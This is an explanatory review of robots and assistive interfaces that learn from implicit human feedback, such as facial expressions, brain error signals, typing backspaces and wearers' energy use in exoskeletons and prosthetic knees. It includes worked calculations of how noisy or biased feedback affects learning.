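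A neural network received the viewer's head movements and facial muscle activity, but no information about the taxi, and output a probability for each of the three events. A single reaction is ambiguous, because a smile can mean satisfaction or frustration. The researchers therefore combined the probabilities over a whole episode to find the ranking of events that best explained the viewer's reactions. On episodes the network had not trained on, its rankings were clearly better than chance. Six of the researchers had tried the same task by eye, and five beat chance on average, but only one by a statistically reliable margin.

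The team then tested the network live with ten new people. The taxi scored better than a random policy in nine of the sessions, and in seven it ended with a ranking that leads to the best behaviour. The network also worked for a robot sorting rubbish. When the researchers ranked eight sequences of robot movements by viewers' average reactions, the order had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true order.

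These viewers sat alone in a room with nothing else to watch. At home, a robot might mistake its owner's smile at a text message for feedback on its behavior. Cui and colleagues also warn that a person could deliberately make faces to manipulate a robot that other people depend on, and that companies could record faces without consent to make advertisements or political messages more persuasive.

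### A robot arm that learned from recorded brain data

Santaniello's team then used the fNIRS decoders to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. The 2026 study used recordings from 21 people and no live participants. The arm practised on its own and learned from stored steps, each paired with the brain signal from that moment. A baseline arm received the same stored steps without the brain signal.

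The researchers tried adding the brain signal to three numbers in the learning algorithm: the reward for a step, the estimated value of an action (Q, from the first section), and the priority that decides how often the algorithm revisits a stored step. For the grading decoders, the new number was

n = (x + c · μ) · β

where x is the old number, c is the decoder's confidence in its grade, μ is the typical value of that number for actions with that grade, and β is a fixed weight. If an action has an estimated value of 2, the decoder is 70% confident that it was good, and good actions are typically worth 3, then with β = 1 the new estimate is 4.1.

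Altering the action values helped most, and altering all three numbers at once did about as well. Altering the priorities helped modestly, and altering the reward made little or no difference. The researchers think action values worked best because they influence the policy most directly. The brain signal improved learning only early in training, and stopped helping once the arm was succeeding more than about a fifth of the time.

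*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) suggests that brain signals can also be useful in the reward. Adding error-related potentials sped up learning for a robot arm with seven joints that had to reach around obstacles. The benefit depended on how much weight the human signal had, and gains were consistent across participants at the weight that had performed best.

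To check that the brain data was responsible for the improvement, Santaniello and colleagues added noise to the decoder's output. As they added more, the gain over the baseline from altering action values shrank. But when they flipped half of all two-grade verdicts, which leaves no information in them, the arm did about as well as with the three-grade decoder. That decoder beat the baseline in most of the tests that used data from people watching. Some of the gain may therefore have come from changing the action values at all, regardless of what the brain data showed.

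A more basic limit is that the decoder's labels came from comparing the robot's actions with those of a near-optimal policy, not from asking participants what they thought. If a participant preferred a slower, more careful movement that the policy would avoid, the decoder would have been trained to classify that person's approval as error. Cui and colleagues also took their labels from the task, but they at least paid their viewers according to the same score. The fNIRS study is better evidence that brain data can speed up learning of a known task than that a robot can learn what a particular person wants.

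### Random errors make learning slower

Suppose a decoder outputs +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and flips each verdict with probability p, whatever the action was. An action that deserves average feedback f will then receive, on average,

(1 − p) · f + p · (−f) = (1 − 2p) · f

For example, accurate feedback might average +0.2 for one action and −0.2 for another. At p = 0.3, these averages shrink to +0.08 and −0.08. The better action still scores higher, but the gap is only 40% as large. Random scatter in an average falls with the square root of the number of readings, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as much feedback to detect the gap as reliably.

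| Share of verdicts flipped | Share of the signal left | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as much |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

At a 50% error rate, no amount of feedback helps, and above that the learner comes to prefer the worse action. If the decoder's accuracy differs between right and wrong actions, the same calculation works with balanced accuracy in place of 1 − p, as long as those two accuracies are the same whichever action the learner takes.

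In practice, agents have learned from quite inaccurate decoders. Poole and Lee describe an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which people watched two clips of an agent's behaviour and silently picked the one they preferred. The software then chose a clip, and an error-related potential meant that it had chosen the wrong one. The decoder was right only 67% of the time, which would require about nine times as much feedback if the errors were random. Yet the agents did only slightly worse than agents trained with deliberate choices. Xu and colleagues used a decoder with 73% accuracy and sped up learning for most participants in simple games.

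The benefit becomes unreliable when feedback accuracy is between 60% and 65%. In a simulated navigation task, Akinola and colleagues found that feedback generally helped when accuracy was above 65%, gave mixed results below that, and did worst near 60%. This fits the arithmetic, since going from 65% to 60% raises the feedback needed from about 11 times to 25 times what error-free feedback would require. The limit isn't fixed, though, since Wang and colleagues got gains at 55% to 60% by asking for feedback only when the agent was unsure and storing only the more reliable answers.

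### Errors that depend on the action can reverse a ranking

More feedback doesn't help if the decoder misses some kinds of mistake more often than others. Suppose a robot can pick up a cup with either of two grips. The first fails 20% of the time, smashing the cup, and the decoder misses 10% of these failures. The second fails 30% of the time, leaving the cup slightly off its saucer, and the decoder misses half of these. If there are no false alarms, the robot detects failures in 18% of attempts with the first grip and 15% with the second, so the second appears to fail less often.

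The robot will choose the second grip, which is actually worse. A thousand more attempts would only make it more certain.

None of these studies measured miss rates separately for each action, but there are reasons to expect the rates to differ. Some of the bad moves in the fNIRS recordings were smooth movements to the wrong place, and others were jerky or sent the block flying. Kim's team found that the moment people recognised an error varied with the direction the arm moved. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which mental arithmetic weakened people's error signals, so a robot that tended to make mistakes while its user was busy would seem to perform better than it did.

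Feedback can mislead a robot even when the decoder reads the person's brain signal correctly. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the robot misreads the person's gesture. Suppose someone gestures left, the sensor records "right", and the arm happens to move left. The person sees the movement they asked for, so their brain produces no error signal, and the robot learns that a gesture to the right means "move left". If the decoder also mistakenly detects an error signal, the two mistakes cancel out and the robot learns correctly by accident.

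### When errors are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose a robot acts correctly 90% of the time, and the decoder monitoring it flags 80% of the robot's errors but also 20% of its correct actions. Out of 100 actions, the decoder flags 8 of the 10 errors and 18 of the 90 correct actions, so only 8 of the 26 flagged actions, or about 31%, are errors.

As the robot improves, a larger share of the alarms are false. If it is right 98% of the time, fewer than 8% of alarms are genuine. Laboratory scores can hide this problem, because experimenters make errors far more common than they would be in a finished product. In the fNIRS recordings of people watching the robot, about half of the robot's actions were bad.

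How much this matters depends on how the robot responds to an alarm. If it switches between two options whenever an alarm sounds, its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, because it abandons more right choices than wrong ones. A robot that averages feedback over many attempts can do much better, because wrong actions still set off alarms more often than right ones. For example, with one of the 2017 participants, the simulated arm made 6 mistakes in 90 actions. The decoder caught all 6 but also raised about 23 false alarms, so only about a fifth of its alarms were genuine. The arm still chose correctly 93% of the time.

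### Measuring the quality of feedback

A single accuracy figure can't distinguish between these problems. If a robot is right 90% of the time, a decoder that never reports an error is 90% accurate, so it looks better than the 80% decoder above, which is far more useful. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* compares its decoder with one that always guesses the more common answer, which is a sensible minimum test. Balanced accuracy also exposes a decoder that never reports errors, by scoring it at 50%.

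A fuller evaluation would report hit rates and false-alarm rates for each person and each kind of action, with errors occurring at a realistic frequency. Metz and colleagues look beyond accuracy and propose seven qualities for judging feedback: expressiveness, cognitive ease, definiteness, context independence, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. Brain signals look promising for cognitive ease, since the person only has to watch. But they are not very expressive when they only signal "error", because that doesn't tell the robot what to do instead.

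### Confidence and repetition

One remedy is to give more weight to the decoder's high-confidence outputs. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) criticises systems that reduce an error-related potential to yes or no, because this discards information. If q is the probability of an error, a system could instead use 1 − 2q as the feedback. A 95% chance of an error then counts as −0.9, and a 55% chance counts as −0.1.

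Ignoring uncertain decoder outputs works only if the decoder's confidence is accurate, which is doubtful for a new user whose brain signals it can barely read. It can also make uneven errors worse. The misplaced cup may produce a weaker brain response than the smashed one, so the system would ignore the second grip's failures first.

Another remedy is to collect several readings and take the majority. If each reading is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, three readings raise accuracy to 78% and five raise it to 84%. But someone who didn't notice a mistake the first time may well miss it again, and repeated viewing is dull. In an experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues describe, some participants grew bored in the second half of the session and their error signals weakened.

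In 2017, Kim's team used a less demanding form of repetition. The decoder checked two overlapping stretches of the same EEG recording, and the robot received a positive reward only if neither showed an error. This makes the robot less likely to be rewarded for a mistake, but it also produces more false alarms. The two stretches are far from independent because they share most of their data.

### Learning how reliable each person is

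If designers know how often a decoder goes wrong for a particular person, they can correct for it. The policy-shaping algorithm in the previous section did this with a single number, C, for the chance that a verdict was correct. With separate figures for the two kinds of mistake, the true error rate is

e = (a − (1 − r)) / (h + r − 1)

where a is the share of actions that set off an alarm, h is the share of errors that the decoder catches, and r is the share of right actions that it passes. For the 80% decoder, alarms on 26% of actions give (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60, which is 10%, the true rate.

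The formula also corrects the ranking of the two grips. Dividing 18% by 0.9 gives 20%, and dividing 15% by 0.5 gives 30%. But the designer needs to know the miss rate for each grip, which requires staging failures with both grips and recording the user's response. That is practical for cups, but much harder for matters of taste, where only the user knows what counts as a mistake.

Reliability also changes over time. Suppose the user of the 80% decoder gets bored and the decoder now catches only 60% of errors. Alarms fall from 26% of actions to 24%, and the formula, still using the old figures, estimates the error rate at about 7%, so the robot appears to have improved even though only the user's attention has changed.

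### Combining feedback with the task's own reward

A learner can rely less on noisy feedback if the task also provides a reward. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, built an agent that learns two separate models. One, Q, predicts long-term reward from the task, and the other, H, predicts the person's feedback, as in TAMER. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

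α_q · Q + α_h · H

The two weights start out equal, but α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. The person therefore guides early exploration, and the task reward gradually becomes dominant.

Tests of this in a maze and a taxi game used simulated observers, which approved of any move towards the goal but sometimes responded late or not at all. Adding the feedback directly to the task reward helped when the feedback arrived on time but not when it was delayed, while DQN-TAMER still did well with delays. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving because it had nothing else to learn from, but DQN-TAMER kept improving.

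Arakawa and colleagues also used the method to train a small robot car in a real maze while a camera recorded a person's face. Happy expressions counted as +1, and angry, sad, fearful, disgusted or contemptuous ones as −1. The software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, which would roughly double the feedback needed if the mistakes were random. The researchers report that the car learned well but don't give a measured comparison with a car trained without facial feedback.

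Phasing out the human signal makes sense in a maze, where the only goal is to reach the exit and the task reward measures that perfectly. It makes less sense for a robot that hands someone a cup, if the task reward counts only successful deliveries and the person also cares how fast the arm moves towards them. As α_h approaches zero, the robot stops responding to the only signal that it should slow down.

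## A typing interface that learns from backspaces

People delete wrong words to correct their text, not to train the software, so a deletion is implicit feedback. It is much easier to interpret than a frown or a brain signal because it refers to one particular action. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) used deletions to improve typing systems for people who cannot operate a keyboard.

X2T, short for "x-to-text", works on top of a person's existing typing system, which the researchers call the *default interface*. This system turns an input, the x, into a word or character. The input can be a webcam image of the eyes, a handwritten letter or a recording from a brain implant. Engineers usually calibrate such a system once, on practice tasks with known answers. It then stays the same as the user's position and the lighting change, and recalibrating it interrupts the user. X2T instead learns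 during ordinary typing.

### From backspace to reward

Gao and colleagues treat typing as a contextual bandit. The context is the user's input, the action is the word the interface selects, and the reward is 0 if the user backspaces and 1 if they don't. The goal is to minimize the total number of backspaces.

A neural network, the reward model, estimates the probability that the user will keep a given word after a given input. It first trains on records from the default interface, which show the user's input, the word the interface chose and whether the user deleted it. Once the user starts typing with X2T, the model also learns from each new selection.

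To choose a word, X2T combines the model's estimate with the default interface's own probability:

π(u | x) ∝ p(r = 1 | x, u) · π̄(u | x)

Here x is the input, u is a possible word, p(r = 1 | x, u) is the predicted chance that the user keeps it, and π̄(u | x) is the default's probability. The sign ∝ means that X2T rescales the products to add up to one. Suppose the default is torn between three words:

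| Word | Default's probability | Predicted success | Product | X2T's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| window | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| winter | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The default would pick "water", but users have tended to delete it after inputs like this one, so X2T favours "window". In the handwriting study, X2T chose at random, using probabilities like these. In the gaze study, it always chose the top option, because random draws added little useful exploration and could lower accuracy.

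The default acts as a safeguard. If the reward model has learned nothing and predicts the same success for every word, multiplying its predictions by the default's probabilities leaves the ranking of words unchanged, and the user gets the system they already had. But the default also limits what X2T can correct. If the default gives a word zero probability, X2T can never choose it. If the default gives a wrong word 98% probability and the right one 1%, X2T keeps choosing the wrong word until that word's predicted success falls to about a hundredth of the right word's.

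### Gaze, handwriting and a brain implant

In the gaze study, 12 people with an average age of 21 typed assigned sentences by looking at one of eight buttons arranged in a circle. Each person first made 250 selections with the default interface, and these supplied the old records for X2T. They then made 250 more with each interface. Half of the people used X2T first, and the other half used the default first. A selection took about four seconds.

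Both interfaces started out equally accurate. The default then got worse, perhaps because people moved their heads or the light changed, while X2T's accuracy stayed about the same. Ten of the 12 participants did better with X2T, and the gain was smaller for people for whom the default already worked well. On a seven-point scale, participants' average agreement that the system selected the words they wanted was 5.42 for X2T and 4.50 for the default.

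The handwriting study used stored drawings from 60 people rather than live typing. The researchers fed the drawings to the interface one at a time, and a program deleted every wrong character. They had deliberately trained the default interface on a different collection of handwriting, and they distorted the drawings to make the task harder. X2T again did clearly better than the default.

This set-up let them remove parts of X2T to see what each contributed. Without the old records, X2T did worse at the start but soon caught up. Without the default's probabilities, it did worse throughout. Without learning during use, it started about as well as the full version but fell far behind later, so it needed to learn from its own mistakes as well as the default's.

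The researchers also trained separate interfaces on four of the writers. Three scored between 97.5% and 99.5% on their own writer and the fourth scored 46.3%, but none got more than about 6% right on anyone else's drawings. Guessing among the 27 characters would give about 4%. Gao and colleagues present this as personalisation, which is accurate for a device with one owner. But such an interface would be useless to a second person who borrowed it, and perhaps to the owner after an injury that changed their handwriting.

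The third study had a single participant, who had a grid of 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain. X2T trained on 2,913 half-second samples of brain activity from earlier sessions, and one selection could supply several samples. In a new session of 300 selections among four buttons, X2T chose correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the default. The default never chose the top button, while X2T chose it in 70.2% of the participant's attempts to select it.

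These figures are weaker evidence about learning from backspaces than they seem. The researchers automated the backspaces to save the participant time, so the feedback was perfect. They also replaced the default's probabilities with equal ones for every button, which disabled the safeguard. With the safeguard on, the default's bias against the top button might have blocked much of the recovery. The researchers also trained the default on older recordings than they used for X2T, and scored it by replaying brain signals that the participant produced while using X2T, so the participant could not adjust to the default's mistakes.

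### Whether the users adapted too

In *co-adaptation*, the user and the system change at the same time, each in response to the other. Gao and colleagues looked for it in the gaze study by training and testing X2T on the eye images that people had produced while using the default. X2T did worse on these than on images people had produced while using X2T. The sentences were the same in both conditions, so the participants had apparently changed how they looked at the buttons.

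People may have become easier for any system to read. To rule this out, the researchers ran the default interface on the images produced for X2T. It did worse than X2T, and they concluded that users had adapted to X2T specifically. But X2T could have done better just because it is the better interface. A stronger test would compare the default's performance on the X2T images with its performance on the images produced for the default. If the X2T images were easier for any system to read, the default should do better on them.

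A University of Washington team led by Amy Orsborn and Sam Burden studied co-adaptation by varying how quickly the system adapted to its users. Gillam's (2026) *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* describes the experiment, in which people used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. The decoder, the software that turns muscle signals into cursor movement, kept adjusting to them. Orange's *co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans* reports that there were 14 participants and that the decoder updated every 20 seconds. When the decoder changed quickly, people tracked the target less well and changed their own muscle strategy less, which suggests that they couldn't keep up.

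The measure of strategy is open to question. The team estimated how strongly each person's muscles responded to the positions of the cursor and target, and treated changes in that estimate as learning. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, proves that such estimates cannot, in general, separate a change in the user from a change in the decoder. For example, a person might always respond with 2 units of effort when the cursor is 2 cm from the target and 5 units when it is 10 cm away. With a poor decoder the gap is usually 10 cm, so the estimate is 0.5 units per centimetre. With a better decoder the gap is usually 2 cm, so the estimate doubles to 1, although the person has learned nothing. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to see how the person responds to changes that neither the person's learning nor the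 decoder's caused.

### When a backspace misleads

X2T assumes that users can always backspace, usually delete wrong choices, and usually keep right ones. The first assumption restricts it to people who can send a reliable yes-or-no signal, for instance by pressing a button or sipping and puffing on a tube. Gao and colleagues suggest that a classifier could eventually read the correction from the user's face or brain activity. *Brain Waves*, in the University of Hong Kong's HKU Bulletin, describes a brain-computer interface that updates its decoder directly from the error-related potentials that follow a wrong choice. That would help people who can't press anything, but it brings back the misses and false alarms of brain signals.

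In the gaze study, people's backspaces matched the other two assumptions in 98.6% of selections. But they were copying set sentences in sessions of about 17 minutes, so they had no reason to change their minds and little time to get tired. Gao and colleagues also tested X2T with deliberately wrong feedback. It beat the default over a wide range of error rates, losing only when half the labels were wrong. However, that test flipped good and bad labels equally often, while a tired user mostly makes one kind of error, leaving wrong words in place.

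Suppose a user looks at "water", but in dim light the default interface gives "window" a probability of 0.6 and "water" 0.4. If the user deletes "window" every time it appears, its predicted success falls towards zero and X2T learns to choose "water". But if the user is tired and leaves 70% of the wrong words in place, while keeping "water" 95% of the time, X2T chooses "window", because multiplying each word's probability by its predicted success gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for "window" and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for "water".

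The reward model still ranks "water" higher, at 0.95 against 0.7, but the default outweighs this difference, so the safeguard that protects a new user now preserves an error. A version that always takes the top option would then stop offering "water" for this input, so the user could not show that they prefer it.

A change of mind causes the opposite error. If the user looks at "water", gets "water", then decides to write "tea" and deletes the word, X2T records a misreading even though the interface had read the user correctly. This does little harm as long as the user also deletes nearly every wrong word. Even if the user deleted half of the correct words, "water" would score 0.20 and "window" close to zero. But if the same user also left 40% of the wrong words in place, "window" would score 0.24, more than "water".

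### Ratings and steering in place of backspaces

Evidence from daily use suggests that people leave many errors uncorrected. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Electrodes in his brain picked up his attempts to speak, and a decoder turned them into text. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute.

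After each sentence, he could correct the text, and he then rated its accuracy. The decoder got 53.3% of sentences completely right. He corrected another 12.9% and left 26.1% as mostly correct. He corrected only about 28% of the sentences with errors. If the system had treated every uncorrected sentence as a success, as X2T does with words, about 39% of those sentences would have contained errors.

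His ratings avoided this problem because the decoder learned only from sentences he had confirmed as correct. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating less than 1% of the time, though the researchers could not check this. Using only confirmed sentences biases the training data, because long sentences are less likely to be entirely right and so are less likely to be included. The decoder therefore gets the least training on the sentences it decodes worst. Sentences he read from a screen partly made up for this, because the researchers knew the correct text.

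Card and colleagues also used a different safeguard from X2T's. Their system set aside about a third of new sentences as a test and kept an update only if the decoder did better on them. This catches updates that make the decoder worse, but not systematic errors in the ratings, which would affect the test sentences too.

The man also switched from voicing his words to mouthing them silently, which he found less tiring. In tests with set sentences, accuracy was above 99% at about 31 words per minute when he voiced them, and 96.5% at about 50 words per minute when he mouthed them. Rewarding a system only for accuracy could have trained it to steer him back towards the more tiring method.

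Some systems can learn without ratings or deletions. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with implants that let people move a cursor by attempting hand movements. The brain signals drift, so after one or two weeks an old decoder typically pulled the cursor to one side about 79% as strongly as the user's hardest push. Their method looks back over the cursor's path, estimates which target the person was probably heading for at each moment, and retrains the decoder as if those estimates were correct, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

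By the end of a 60-day simulation, a decoder that never retrained took 9.57 seconds to reach each target. One that retrained daily on inferred targets took 1.50 seconds, about the same as one given the true targets. One person then used the method for a month without calibration on known targets, and it consistently beat both alternatives the researchers tried.

The method relies on the user correcting the cursor when it veers off, because the corrected path shows where they wanted to go. Wilson and colleagues found that the method failed on recordings made long after the decoder's training, because the user in a recording cannot respond to the decoder's errors. It could also fail in live use if control became so poor that the user never reached the target.

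### Sharing control of the action

X2T predicts which word the user meant, but the user still has to select every word. In *shared autonomy*, the system also carries out part of the action. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system that combines scalp recordings with a camera. An AI "co-pilot" uses the camera to infer what the user is trying to do and helps move a cursor or robot arm. All four participants finished both test tasks significantly faster with it. A participant who was paralysed from the waist down used the arm to move four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the co-pilot, and could not complete the task without it.

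That is a large practical gain, but faster completion doesn't show that the person's own control improved. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, recommends reporting the user's improvement separately from the model's. The distinction matters most in rehabilitation. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that too much help there can remove the effort and errors people need to relearn a movement.

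Users of shared systems also need a way to object. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, another review, describes a robot by Batzianoulis and colleagues that steers around obstacles on its own while the user watches. If the user dislikes the path, their error-related potential acts as a veto, and the robot learns their preferences. The decoder was right about 70% of the time during continuous use, and the robot gave more weight to signals that were more likely to be real errors. After three to five demonstrations, users needed to intervene significantly less often.

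## Exoskeletons, prosthetic knees and wheelchairs tuned to the body

An exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the legs, has to push at the right moment of each step, and that moment differs from person to person. Wearers can't state it as a number, so engineers try different timings and measure the wearer. For healthy walkers they usually measure energy use, since people tend to walk in ways that save energy.

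### Searching for a pattern of assistance

*Human-in-the-loop optimisation* is a search for good device settings that uses measurements of the wearer as the score. Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, used it on an exoskeleton that helps the ankle push off. Four numbers describe the pattern of assistance: how strong the push gets, when it peaks, how long it takes to build up and how long it takes to fade. The standard laboratory search goes like this:

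1. The software proposes eight patterns, scattered around its current best guess.
2. The person walks on a treadmill with each pattern for two minutes, while equipment measures the oxygen and carbon dioxide in their breath. The software estimates energy use from these.
3. It ranks the eight patterns by energy use.
4. It moves its best guess to a weighted average of the best patterns, adjusts how widely to scatter the next eight, and starts again.

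Each round, or generation, takes 16 minutes of walking. Slade and colleagues ran eight generations, so tuning four parameters took 128 minutes.

More complicated devices take much longer to tune. In *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*, Franks, Bryan and colleagues (2021) tuned as many as 22 parameters. Each of the four participants spent at least 50 hours on the experiments, and all four co-authored the study, because nobody else could spare the time. Assisting the whole leg halved the energy they used to walk, compared with wearing the same device switched off. The device weighs 13.5 kg, though, so some of that saving only offset the effort of carrying it.

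This is trial and error with a reward (low energy use), but it isn't full RL. It searches for a single set of numbers to use on every step, much like a bandit with no context. An RL policy would choose an action for each state, such as more help on a slope, and would account for how one choice affects the next. Slade and colleagues made their exoskeleton respond to walking speed, but with a hand-written rule that blends the best settings for slow, normal and fast walking.

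### Slow breathing, tired legs and practice

The ranking assumes that differences among the eight scores come only from the patterns. This is hard to achieve because breathing responds slowly to changes in the muscles' energy use. As an invented example, suppose the measured energy rate covers half of the remaining distance to its true level every 30 seconds, and a person switches from a pattern that requires 4 watts per kilogram to one that requires 3. The reading is 3.5 after 30 seconds and about 3.06 after two minutes. With short trials, a good pattern would score worse if it followed a bad one. Franks and colleagues fitted a curve to each two-minute recording to estimate where it would settle, but breath measurements are also noisy, which adds error to the estimate.

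Fatigue can make a pattern tested in the sixteenth minute look worse than the same pattern tested in the first. Practice has the opposite effect, and it can be large. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, cite a study in which two half-hour training sessions cut energy use by a further 8.6%, and another in which people improved for about 109 minutes of walking over several days. Collins and Atkeson, in *NRI INT Individualized Co Robotics*, report that becoming an expert takes longer than most experiments last. A beginner would therefore still be learning to walk in the device for most of a 128-minute search, and patterns tested late would score better partly because of that practice.

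Slade and colleagues reduced the problem by recruiting only people with at least eight hours of practice. In their final comparison of different kinds of assistance, they also tested the conditions in an order such as ABCDDCBA. This gives each condition the same average position, so a steady drift affects them all equally. It doesn't completely cancel a drift that is fast at first and then levels off, as improvement with practice often does. The search lacks this protection because the person tries each pattern only once.

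### Ankle sensors in place of breath

To make the method work outside the laboratory, Slade and colleagues replaced the breath measurements with a model that compares patterns using ankle movement. They trained it on data from an earlier experiment in which ten people walked with about 3,600 patterns while researchers recorded their breath and the exoskeleton's sensor readings. Given two patterns, the model compares their settings and the resulting ankle angles and speeds, then outputs the probability that walking with the first takes less energy. Each pattern's score is the sum of its probabilities against all the others. With three patterns, for example, if the model assigns a 90% probability to the lower-energy pattern in each pair, the scores are 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2.

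Movement settles much faster than breathing, so the software needs only 30 seconds per pattern. It discards the first six strides with each new pattern because people change their ankle movements a lot during them. The full search took 32 minutes instead of 128. In tests with nine people, it found settings within 5% of those from the breath-based search, and both sets of settings saved similar amounts of energy.

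The model's prediction is a proxy reward, and only part of it reflects how the individual wearer responds. On the training data, about 60% of the weight in its predictions came from one setting, the time of the peak push, with the latest possible peak scoring highest. That is more like a general rule about ankles than feedback from the person. About a third of the weight came from ankle movement, which does reflect the wearer's response.

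Ten people then used a portable version on a public pavement for an hour, walking in short bouts at different speeds while the device tuned itself. It needed 44 steps in a row to evaluate each pattern. The researchers checked the result with breath measurements. Compared with walking in normal shoes, participants chose to walk 9% faster and used 17% less energy to cover the same distance.

These gains were roughly twice those from a generic pattern, which suggests that personalisation was worthwhile, though some of the difference could come from tuning for outdoor walking instead of for the individual. The generic pattern came from treadmill tests, and people used stronger pushes outdoors. Slade and colleagues acknowledge that a generic pattern based on outdoor walking might have done better.

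### Whether people prefer what saves energy

Only six of the ten outdoor walkers said they would choose the exoskeleton over normal shoes for the same route. People evidently care about things besides energy, and a search that minimises energy does not account for them.

Schäfer and colleagues let wearers tune a hip exoskeleton themselves. Eleven people who had never used an exoskeleton walked on a treadmill and used a thumbstick to adjust four timings in the assistance pattern until they were happy with it. This took 10.9 minutes on average, with about 19 seconds on each setting. The preferred patterns differed widely between people. Walking with them took 16.6% less energy than walking with the device producing no torque, and the researchers estimate about 13% less than walking without the device.

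They also tested whether people had found an energy minimum by shifting one timing at a time, up to 8% of a stride earlier or later, and energy use didn't change significantly. A wearer could therefore move some way from the lowest-energy setting for comfort without using much more energy. People probably couldn't have tuned by energy alone, either. Franks and colleagues cite evidence that people notice a change in energy use only when it reaches about 20%, which is more than the average saving from switching the assistance on. Differences between two reasonable settings would be much harder to feel.

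Preferred and energy-saving settings seem to overlap without being the same. On average, the preferred timings were within 12% of a stride of those found in three energy-based studies, and some were within about 1%. However, Schäfer and colleagues didn't search for each participant's own energy minimum, so their results can't show how much extra energy a person uses with the pattern they prefer. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports no such search either. Its assistance cut energy use by 8.6% to 13.0% in three tasks, and by 4.5% outdoors, compared with wearing no exoskeleton, but other settings might have saved more.

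Preferences can also be an unreliable guide. Everyone in Schäfer's study started from the same setting, and individuals explored only about half the range that the group covered, so some may have liked an untried setting better. They were also beginners, whose preferences might change with practice. Even with their preferred torque pattern, participants felt less in control of their own movements than with no torque, scoring 0.49 rather than 0.80 on a questionnaire.

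### Teaching a prosthetic knee to bend

A powered prosthetic knee has a more obvious target than an exoskeleton, since it can try to move like an ordinary knee. Many such knees behave like an adjustable spring with a brake:

torque = stiffness × (resting angle − knee angle) − damping × knee speed

If the stiffness is 2 newton-metres per degree, the resting angle is 5° and the knee is bent to 15°, the spring pushes the knee back towards 5° with a torque of 20 newton-metres. Damping resists the movement. The knee uses different values of stiffness, resting angle and damping in each of four phases of a step, so specialists have 12 numbers to set, usually by hand.

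Yue Wen, Jennie Si, He Huang and their colleagues have spent years automating this with RL. In each phase, the state is how far the knee's peak angle and timing are from their targets. The action is a change to that phase's three numbers, and the reward is higher when the remaining error is smaller. The learned policy specifies how to correct an error, for instance how much to soften the knee when it bends 5° too little. Unlike the settings an exoskeleton search finds for one person, this kind of policy can carry over to someone whose knee starts with different errors.

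Li, Wen and colleagues developed a version that can learn from stored data as well as live walking, and found that it significantly reduced tuning time (*Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, 2020). Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues applied it to a prosthetic knee already on the market (*Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, 2026). They trained a policy on treadmill data from one person and used it to tune the knee for three others on a five-metre walkway. All three reached the target within 8 to 18 adjustments, or 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking, and the error in the knee's movement fell by 64% to 90% on average.

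That is fast enough for a clinic appointment. But none of the four had an amputation (the three wore the knee on an adapter), and the improvement was in how closely the knee matched its target, which doesn't show that walking felt easier or safer.

### When the walker changes too

The knee's movement depends on the walker as well as the motor. *Human-prosthesis cooperation* (Fylstra, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied this with seven people without amputations and four with an amputation through the thigh or knee. The software adjusted the 12 numbers every four strides. It stopped when the peak angles were within 2° of the target and the timings within 3% in eight of ten successive checks. In earlier work, the peak angles had reached their targets more easily than the timings, because the walker decides when the foot lands and when it leaves the ground.

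The researchers therefore enlisted participants' help by showing them on a screen how long they stood on the prosthetic leg at each step. They asked participants to keep that time steady at a length they found comfortable. Tuning then took fewer adjustments for people without amputations but more for the four with them. Three needed only a few extra, but the fourth needed about 20 more, and his sideways margin of balance shrank by 23%. Fylstra and colleagues suspect that watching the screen distracted him or that he changed his gait to meet the goal; either way, he was not walking in the way the policy had learned to correct.

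The team also asked people to spend longer on the prosthetic leg with each step, since many amputees spend less time on it than on the other leg. Participants with amputations increased their time on it from 0.96 to 1.06 seconds, and their steps became more even. The team then used the software to tune the knee to this improved gait, hoping the new settings would help people maintain it. After a ten-minute rest and without the screen, participants returned to roughly their old timing, and as a group they walked no more evenly with these settings than with the others. A few individuals did walk more evenly, so the settings may matter for some people.

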